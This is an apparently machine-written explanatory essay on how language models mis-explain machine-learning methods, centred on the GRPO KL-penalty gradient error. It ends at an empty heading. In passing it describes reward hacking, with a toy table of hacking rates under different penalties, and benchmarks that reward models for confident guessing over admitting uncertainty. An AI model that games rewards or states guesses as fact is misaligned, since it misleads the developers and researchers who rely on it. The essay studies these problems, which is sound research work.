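# Relying on language models to explain machine learning methods in alignment research

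## What researchers ask language models to explain, and how the answers go wrong

Many people who study machine learning now consult language models as they would a textbook or a well-read colleague. They include researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. These researchers ask a model how a training method works or what a piece of code does, and build on the answer.

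Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a training method makes models flatter their users. The researcher has skimmed the paper that introduced the method and asks a language model to explain the rest. The answer, which is clear and well organised, describes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, so the researcher designs an experiment that varies the penalty's strength. If the penalty enters the calculation somewhere other than where the answer puts it, the experiment varies something other than what the researcher intended, and the results may still look orderly.

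A mistake of this kind happens in three steps: a model gives a wrong explanation, a reader does not notice the error, and a study relies on the explanation. No study seems to have followed all three steps. Hallucination tests cover only the first, by measuring how often a model's statements are false.

### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit. In pretraining, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient has one entry for each weight,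 showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

Everything after that is post-training, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, commonly with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the starting model. Preference optimisation uses the same sort of comparisons more directly. Its best-known form, direct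 preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

Much alignment research concerns these post-training methods because developers use them to shape how a model behaves. In automated alignment research, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) do some or all of the work, as Anthropic's automated researchers did in 2026. In such projects, the reader of an explanation may also be a model.

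### What a reader can check an explanation against

Explanations of published methods are the easiest to check, because the reader can compare them with the formula in the paper. Often there is also code, but it does not always implement the method the paper describes, so a careful reader looks at both.

Researchers can check an explanation of what a piece of code does by running the code. A researcher who doubts an explanation of a loss function can run the function on two examples and compare the result with a calculation done by hand. This is a strong check on what the code computes, but it provides little evidence about why the author wrote it that way, and the reason may not be in the file.

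An explanation is harder to check when the model devised the method itself, because there is no earlier paper to compare it with. The write-up comes from the same system that made the method, so agreement between the two proves little. Researchers can still check the write-up against the code, the training logs and new experiments. To test a claim that one component caused an improvement, they can remove that component, train again and see whether the improvement disappears. This can take as much compute as the original experiment.

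### Kinds of error

The errors themselves differ, and a check that catches one may miss another. These are the main types, each with an example:

- A false statement: "In RLHF, people rate every answer that the model produces during training." In the usual form, the reward model does that rating.
- An omitted condition: "A step against the gradient lowers the loss." It does if the step is small enough. A large step can overshoot and raise the loss.
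- An overgeneralisation: "Language models inevitably hallucinate." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a result of this sort for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. They also describe a simple exception: a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.
- An invented source: in May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. They got three different titles, all wrong. The Llama model's version was a 2007 thesis at MIT; Kalai wrote the real one at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.
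- A right description with a wrong reason: "Direct preference optimisation needs no reward model, because it makes no use of human preferences." The first half is correct. The method does use preferences, and the trained model's own probabilities do the job of the reward model.

Omissions are probably the hardest of these errors to spot, since every sentence in the answer can be true. Newer models don't always omit less. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, one of the company's coding tests, because it more often left out key facts. Wrong reasons matter a great deal to anyone designing an experiment, because experiments usually work by varying a supposed cause.

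An error is also different from misplaced confidence. An error is a false statement, while confidence is misplaced when how sure a statement sounds doesn't match how often statements of that kind turn out right. Someone who makes ten claims, each with 90% confidence, and gets nine right has made one error, but their confidence was appropriate. A lucky guess stated as fact is correct, but the confidence is misplaced. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but even a reader who didn't know this could tell that the confidence was misplaced, because at least two of the dates had to be wrong.

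A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and they note that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. If a model gives a wrong explanation without warning that it is unsure, a researcher may use that explanation in an experiment instead of checking the paper first.

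### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two stages of training. Their account of pretraining compares producing true statements with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and false. The test set for the sorting is half valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. Any base model can serve as the sorter. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is then:

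error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold.

The proof has two halves. If the model sorts a falsehood as valid, it produces that falsehood with a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. If the model sorts valid statements as false, then part of the training text lies below the threshold, and the model must place the same amount of its own probability there, to within δ. The valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and falsehoods hold the rest.

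For birthdays, the correction terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore produce falsehoods at least 19.5% minus δ of the time. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were above zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities could still lower the loss. All this assumes error-free training text.

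How bad the sorting gets depends on whether the facts follow patterns that a model can learn. Spelling has such patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They use the share of facts seen once to estimate the share never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

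Training methods are presumably harder for a language model to learn than spelling, which follows patterns, but easier than birthdays, which do not. Thousands of web pages describe the general idea of RLHF, but the exact place of a term in one paper's formula, or the setting that made one experiment work, may appear only in a single appendix, and a model could not infer it from a pattern. Applying the theorem by Kalai and colleagues to such details is an extrapolation, because it covers arbitrary facts, not formulas. A model can also learn a mistake about a popular method if many pages repeat it, a problem Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out."

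Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right on each of 100 questions, guessing every time earns it about 20 points and produces about 80 false answers. A model that always abstains gives no false answers but scores 0, so it ranks lower. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

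They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only when p is greater than t. For the guess with a 20% chance of being right, abstaining is better if the penalty is more than a quarter of a point.

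| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold t | Average score, 20% guess | Average score, 60% guess | Average score, 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(For t = 0.75 the paper itself prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Human sources need checking too.)

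The arithmetic is clearly right, but how much it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show what a model that maximises its test score would do, but they don't train two models under different marking rules and compare them. Their account does fit how recent models trade off knowledge against caution.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private, open-ended questions, and models get no tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 11%, the two lowest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.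 In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and answered about one in nine of the rest wrongly, so its error rate over the whole test was a little under 5%. For Claude Opus 5.5, Artificial Analysis gives an overall score of 48, which implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong if the score is right answers minus wrong ones (the Gemini figures fit that reading). Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have got more questions right than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong. Carbon got 10 points more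 right than Argon, but had a higher hallucination rate.

Subtracting wrong answers from right ones is equivalent to using the penalty of 1 in the table above, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Artificial Analysis has moved its headline index partly in this direction. In the version it announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

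Models have improved a lot on this test. When it came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the best overall score was 4.8. Carbon scores 54. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, but it removed ones that models had already mastered, which if anything makes the newer version harder.

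It is unclear how far any of this applies to explanations of training methods. A research assistant in 2026 can usually search the web and open the paper, and search reduces hallucination. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, search does not change the incentive to guess when it finds nothing. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that is asked about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

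Longer explanations are also more likely to contain an error. The benchmark tests single facts, while an explanation of a training method makes many claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long answer as an error if it contains even one falsehood. By that standard, an explanation with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only about a 60% chance of being correct.

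## A training formula that is often explained wrongly: the KL penalty in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers widely use it to train language models on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answers. As in RLHF, the formula includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for diverging from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

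GRPO estimates how far the two models have drifted apart with an estimator known as K3. K3 is unbiased (right on average), but training uses only its gradient, which is the gradient of a different penalty from the one in GRPO's formula. K3 being unbiased therefore doesn't show that the penalty works as intended, although this is a common explanation.

### How GRPO works

For each question, GRPO goes through the same steps:

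1. The model writes a group of answers, say 16.
2. A checking program or a reward model gives each answer a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one round.
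5. The same adjustment includes the KL penalty for each token, multiplied by a strength setting, β.

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict scores. GRPO compares the answers with each other instead, so it doesn't need the second model. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss. This matters because the training program treats a reward as a fixed number but differentiates a loss.

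### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to an output y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. There are two versions:

reverse KL = average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over outputs drawn from the trained model

forward KL = average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from the reference model

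The reverse and forward KL are both zero when the models agree and positive otherwise, but their values usually differ. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and the trained model gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the reference model gives it 0.5. The reverse KL is then about 0.37 and the forward KL about 0.51.

Reverse KL is large when the trained model often produces things that the reference almost never would. Forward KL is large when the trained model has stopped producing things that the reference often would. GRPO's formula contains the reverse KL. (Usage varies: Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for the divergence defined here as forward.)

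### Three ways to estimate it

A language model can produce far too many different texts for anyone to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from a sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many later papers cite, compared three estimators. With r = q(y)/p(y), for an output y drawn from the trained model, they are:

- K1 = −log r
- K2 = ½(log r)²
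- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the quantity averaged in the definition of KL divergence, so it is right on average. But it is noisy, and it is negative for many individual outputs even though the true divergence never is. K3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero, so K3 is also right on average. The added term cancels part of the noise and keeps every estimate from falling below zero.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for K2 and K3. When the true KL was 0.5, K2 was 25% too high on average, while K3 had no bias and the smallest standard deviation. On this evidence Schulman called K3 "a strictly better estimator", which is fair for measuring a divergence, the post's only subject. The post mentions that people often track KL as a diagnostic, but it never discusses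 gradients.

### Why a right value can give a wrong gradient

The average of an estimator f over the model's outputs depends on the weights in two ways. Changing the weights changes f for each output, and it also changes how often each output occurs. By the product rule:

gradient of the average of f = average of (gradient of f) + average of (f × gradient of log p)

A GRPO program draws a sample, then differentiates f while treating that sample as fixed. This gives the first term on the right and omits the other. The remaining term depends on the estimator. We assume the samples are on-policy, meaning they come from the current model rather than an earlier version.

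The gradient of K1 is the gradient of log p, since q doesn't change. Its average is the sum of p × (gradient of p)/p over all outputs, which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the average is zero. So using K1 as a loss adds noise but no penalty, and the whole gradient of the reverse KL is in the term that the program leaves out, the average of log(p/q) × gradient of log p.

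Differentiating K2 gives log(p/q) times the gradient of log p. Although K2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, it has the right gradient when used as a loss.

The gradient of K3 is (1 − r) × gradient of log p. The first term, gradient of log p, averages to zero, as with K1. The second term, −r × gradient of log p, averages to minus the sum of q × gradient of log p, because multiplying r = q/p by the sampling probability p leaves q. This is the gradient of the forward KL.

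Tang and Munos derived all three results, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains them too. Tang and Munos also show how accidental K3's effect is. If the extra term r − 1 is multiplied by any number λ, the estimator is still unbiased, but its gradient as a loss is λ times the gradient of the forward KL. So one unbiased estimator can apply a double penalty and another none, even though their average values are the same.

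### A two-outcome example

An example with two possible outputs shows the difference. The model gives the first output probability p, and the reference model gives it probability q. The model has one adjustable parameter, the logit of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p.

For the reverse KL, the gradient is p × (1 − p) × log(p/q) from the first output, minus (1 − p) × p × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) from the second. This simplifies to p(1 − p)(logit p − logit q). When K3 is used as a loss, the first output contributes (p − q)(1 − p) and the second contributes (p − q)p, which add up to p − q.

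| p (model) | q (reference) | Gradient of the reverse KL | Average gradient of K3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.49 |

When the two models are close, the gradients agree. At p = 0.99, K3 pulls the model back almost eleven times as hard as the intended penalty. In the last row, the model has started producing an output that the reference almost never produced, and K3 pulls less than half as hard as it should, so no single change to β could correct both errors.

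### How widespread the mistake is

Tang and Munos reported seeing estimators differentiated this way in several open-source projects and papers. They named TRL and Open Instruct, two libraries for training language models, along with the published pseudocode for GRPO and later papers that borrowed from it. They didn't survey the field, so there is no figure for how many projects had the problem.

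Zhang (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, noticed at about the same time that K3 as a loss enforces the forward KL. Tang and Munos write that they regard this as a bug, while Zhang's paper treats it as one design among several. Both positions seem tenable, since forward KL is a legitimate penalty and someone who wants it can use K3 on purpose. But it is wrong to say that K3 as a loss enforces the reverse KL because it estimates the reverse KL without bias.

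Versions of that explanation appear in papers from before and after the correction. *Logic-RL* (February 2025) uses K3 as a loss on the grounds that it is "a more stable and reliable measure of divergence during training." A year later, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes GRPO's objective with the reverse KL, calls the per-token estimator unbiased and then differentiates it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that K3 helps stabilise training because it has low variance and is never negative. Most of these statements are true of K3 as a measure of divergence, so a reader who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

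Some textbooks now include the correction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an online overview that its author has since updated, states that K3 is unbiased but its gradient is biased, and repeats the advice to use K2.

### What happens in real training

Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 possible outputs matched the algebra. As the sample size grew, the correct gradient estimates kept getting more accurate, while the error in the estimates from using K1 or K3 as a loss levelled off at a high value. When the only goal was to reduce the reverse KL, it rose with K1 as the loss, probably because the updates were random drift. It fell with K3 as the loss, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.

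Their results on language models were mixed. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty (β = 0.001). For a given amount of drift, the model earned similar rewards with K3 as a loss and with the correct gradient. The trained model stayed near the reference, where the two gradients point in almost the same direction. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the KL divergence between them. These models started far apart, and K3 made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

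In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison. They tested K1 and K3 each in the reward and in the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β from 0.05 to 1. They mostly used RLOO, a simpler relative of GRPO, to isolate the effect of the penalty.

| Estimator and place | Gradient of the reverse KL | What happened in training |
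|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, lower scores |

K1 works in the reward because putting it there adds the gradient term that is missing when the penalty is in the loss, and for K1 that term is the whole gradient. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher on mathematics tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (both relative to the K3 scores). For Llama, the gains were about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the other subjects.

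These numbers probably don't measure the effect of the wrong direction alone, because the comparison changes two things at once. K1 in the reward also accounts for each token's effect on later tokens, while K3 in the loss doesn't. Shah and colleagues looked for a mechanism and found that the forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss, as the algebra would suggest, but they say this doesn't directly explain the difference in scores. The results also don't show that a penalty helps. Weaker penalties gave higher scores, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best.

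### Which fixes developers have adopted

DeepSeek changed the formula in its December 2025 technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. For on-policy samples this ratio equals 1, so the value of the penalty doesn't change. But the ratio's gradient is the gradient of log p, so differentiating the product restores the missing term.

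DeepSeek said it made the change for stability. When the trained model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does, the old K3 gradient can put a very large weight on that token. If the trained model's probability is 0.001 and the reference's is 0.5, K3 pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 499, compared with about 6 for K2. The trained model rarely samples such a token, but a single one can dominate an update. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

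Others switched to K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) cites Tang and Munos for this choice and reports that K2 was crucial for stable learning in a test on Sudoku puzzles. Shah and colleagues list settings for three libraries (VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL) that put K1 in the reward, and note that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. Many recipes for training reasoning now have no KL term, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, though Open Instruct still applies one directly in the loss.

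The fixes also work only under certain conditions. The result for K2 holds for a single choice, such as one token. In a long answer, an early token also affects which tokens come later, and Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token loss captures only part of the full gradient, even with the right estimator. Moving the penalty into the reward solves that problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, but GRPO then divides the penalised rewards by their standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed with this method in all three Qwen models tested.

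Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantage from the original rewards and then subtract, for each token, the sum of K1 over that token and all later ones. This gives a better gradient, but it did not reliably improve test scores. On their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the method beat the usual KL loss on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the 4-billion-parameter model it did worse on four of the six, scoring 41.1% against 46.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

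### How the error could mislead a study of reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns high rewards in ways its developers didn't intend, for example by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. He, Qu and colleagues explain in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that limiting reward hacking is one of the main reasons for the KL penalty. An alignment researcher might reasonably want to test how well the penalty works by training with several values of β and recording how often the model hacks.

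Suppose the researcher asks a language model about the penalty, learns that K3 is unbiased, and runs the experiment with K3 in the loss. The two-outcome example shows what might happen. Let the first output be a hack that the reference model produces 1% of the time, with a reward of 1, and the second an honest answer with a reward of 0. Training settles where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel, which is at logit p = logit q + 1/β for the reverse KL and at p(1 − p) = β(p − q) for K3 as a loss.

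| β | Hacking rate with the reverse KL | Hacking rate with K3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

At β = 0.5, the researcher would see the model hack half the time and might conclude that KL penalties of this strength do little. The penalty in the paper's formula would have kept hacking to 7%. At β = 0.1, the penalty would instead look slightly more protective than it should. The example uses plain rewards without GRPO's normalisation, so the percentages would differ in a real run. Where the model stays close to the reference, there may be no visible difference between the two penalties.

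A researcher wouldn't see the problem in the training logs. If the program reports the average of K3 on fresh samples, that number is a correct estimate of the reverse KL, even while the updates penalize the forward KL. The researcher could plot hacking against measured KL accurately and still be wrong about which penalty produced the result.

Using K3 as a loss can also make theoretical predictions fail. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines what happens when developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal model after k rounds at strength β is the same as after one round at strength β/k. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's score followed this prediction, but the true reward was much higher with the replacements than with a smaller β. The prediction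 assumes the optimum under the reverse KL, and K3 as a loss has a different optimum. A researcher who used K3 and saw the prediction fail might blame reward hacking when the cause was the loss.

### How to catch it with a toy calculation

A researcher can find this error in a few minutes with the two-outcome model, because it allows exact calculation with no sampling:

1. Set p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 and compute the reverse KL from its definition. It is 0.3681.
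2. Raise the logit of p by 0.01 and compute it again. It is now 0.3700, so the gradient is about 0.2.
3. Differentiate K3 for each of the two outputs, holding the output fixed as the training program does, and average the results with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The answer is 0.4.

A researcher who tested only p = 0.51 would miss the error in the loss, because the two gradients agree there to three decimal places. Checking the average value of K3 wouldn't reveal the error either, since that average is correct (0.3681). The calculation has to test the gradient, which is what training uses, and it is best run on the library's own loss function, because the code may differ from the paper.

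All of this evidence concerns mistakes in code and papers that people published. None of these works tested whether language models repeat the mistake when asked about GRPO, so they provide no error rate for models. Models could plausibly repeat it because they learn from this literature, including its mistakes. But the correction has been public since June 2025, and a recent model may have learned both accounts. Which one it gives could depend on how the researcher phrases the question. A model can truthfully answer "Is K3 unbiased?" without correcting the mistake, while "What is the expected gradient of K3 as a loss?" is directly about it.

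## How often models misread machine learning papers and code

Several groups have tested how well models read machine learning papers and code in general. Most of these tests give the model the paper, so its mistakes come more from misreading or filling in gaps than from poor memory. A benchmark called Tampered ML tests a different skill, judging whether an experiment is sound.

### Questions about settings and implementation

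*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, April 2026) contains the test closest to a researcher's everyday questions. Liu and colleagues want researchers to publish a structured package for AI agents, with separate files for claims, code, settings and failed attempts. They asked a model the same questions about this package and about the ordinary PDF with its GitHub repository.

Most of the questions concerned 23 machine learning papers, nearly all from the 2024 ICML conference. Fifteen had a repository the model could search. Each paper came with ten general questions, on things like the architecture, the main results and the reasons for a design choice, and five questions on implementation and configuration, such as the optimiser's settings or the preprocessing steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question in a fresh session, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answer against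 a reference. A correct answer scored 1, one with the main point but missing details scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

| Questions | Number | Score from PDF and repository | Score from structured package |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on the 23 papers | 230 | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| Implementation and configuration | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| All questions | 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% |

The last row includes seven programming tasks that have no published paper, so a language model wrote substitutes. Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7% on the questions about failed attempts at these tasks, which the substitutes hardly mentioned. The overall figure of 72.4% therefore understates how well Sonnet 4.6 reads real papers, since it scored 82.5% on the 23 papers alone.

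Details seem hard to get right even with the paper open. Sonnet 4.6 got about nine-tenths of the marks on general questions but only two-thirds on configuration questions. Some of the missing third comes from incomplete answers, which get half marks. A model also loses the mark if it truthfully answers "the paper doesn't give this value" when the reference contains one. The published scores don't separate these cases from false statements, so the missing third isn't an error rate.

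Some of the answers weren't in the material the model was given. The papers come from PaperBench, a benchmark in which experts listed everything needed to reproduce each paper. Liu and colleagues used a language model to compare 8,921 of these requirements with the PDFs, and it classified only 45.4% as fully specified. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) were the most common gap. The structured packages drew on the experts' lists, which the model reading the PDF and repository didn't have. So the jump from 67.8% to 92.6% reflects extra information as well as better organisation, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

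When a question can't be answered, the safe response is to say so. The test included 26 unanswerable questions, and the model scored 86.5% on abstaining from them with the ordinary sources. That is fairly good, but the sample is small, and an invented hyperparameter would be hard for a reader to notice.

### Questions that experts designed to be hard

Scores are far lower on *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 AI papers. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got 39.95% right, and GPT-5 got 38.71%. The human answerers, who had all published in AI, got 48.14%.

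These figures are a poor measure of everyday error because the questions were written to be difficult. Ten people with research experience each chose papers they knew well and wrote questions about them. They tested every question on three weaker models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and GLM-4-Flash) and had to replace it with a harder version if any of the three answered correctly. About 67% of the questions failed this check at first, even though the instructions already asked for misleading options and for answers that no one could find by keyword search. The writers also earned a bonus if the human answerers were slow or wrong.

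Suppose a researcher has 100 ordinary questions about a paper, and such a filter removes the 90 that the weaker models can answer. A stronger model that answers all 90 correctly, plus four of the other ten, is 94% accurate on the researcher's questions but only 40% accurate on the ten that remain.

Marking was also strict. In 315 of the 403 questions, two or three options were correct, and a model had to pick exactly the right set. A model that picked only two of three correct options scored zero.

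Human experts answered 21% of the questions correctly within 20 minutes, not the 48.14% that Dai and colleagues report for that time limit. By the paper's own counts, the experts got 85 of 403 questions right within the limit and another 109 after it. The 48.14% figure includes all 194 correct answers.

Dai and colleagues labelled the remaining 209 questions "hard" because the human answerer got them wrong. No model got more than two of these right, which is worse than random guessing should do. Each question has four options, of which two or three are correct, so there are ten possible answers and a guess would be right about one time in ten. Either the models are repeatedly misled in the same ways or some of the official answers are wrong. A separate group of checkers did reach the official answers, but they had the writer's chosen excerpts to guide them. DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher,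 82%, on the questions that the humans got right.

Longer reasoning often made answers worse. When Dai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its score fell from 39.95% to 29.78%. In over half of a sample of 30 wrong answers from models that reasoned before answering, the model had first reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In other cases, the model relied on what it had learned in training instead of on the paper. With a method as well known as GRPO, a model could easily repeat the usual explanation even if the paper in its prompt contradicts it. The models in this test came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reason more reliably.

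### Mistakes in papers that models write

Explaining a whole method is harder than answering one question because the model has to choose what to include and may make up missing details. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task by asking coding agents to reconstruct 51 recent papers from major conferences using partial material. For each paper, the agent received a summary of about 460 words, the figures and tables, the bibliography with abstracts and, where available, the code.

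They counted errors in two stages:

1. GPT-5.4 listed the checkable claims in the new paper and compared them with the original. It classed each claim as supported, neutral (absent from the original but not in conflict with it) or contradictory.
2. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, checked the contradictory claims again, using the original's text, tables and code.

The main metric is the number of major contradictions, such as wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of the method. Another score, out of 5, measures how well the new paper covers the key points of the original.

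| Agent and model | Major contradictions per paper | Of these, in the method section | Coverage of key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 3.86 |

Sonnet 4.6's papers covered the originals best but contradicted them more than three times as often as GPT-5.4's did, so a reader who judged by completeness would choose the less accurate papers. The difference in errors may be partly because a paper that makes more specific claims has more chances to get one wrong, and Miyai and colleagues report errors per paper, not per claim.

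One of the originals describes PINO, a method for generating the movements of groups of people. To keep people from overlapping, its loss penalises any two who come closer than a minimum distance. The version by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 adds a term that penalises people for being too far apart. It also makes the first person the reference for everyone who joins later, whereas the original allows any earlier person to be the reference. Both inventions are sensible design choices, so someone who hadn't read the original would have little reason to doubt them. In all, the new version had 13 major contradictions with the original.

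Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged contradictions by hand and found that 96% were genuine. They didn't search for errors the process missed, so the real numbers may be higher. GPT-5.4 also screened its own papers in the first stage. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its count of 3.0 is too low. The hand check wouldn't reveal this because it only covered claims that GPT-5.4 had flagged.

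### When the paper and the code disagree

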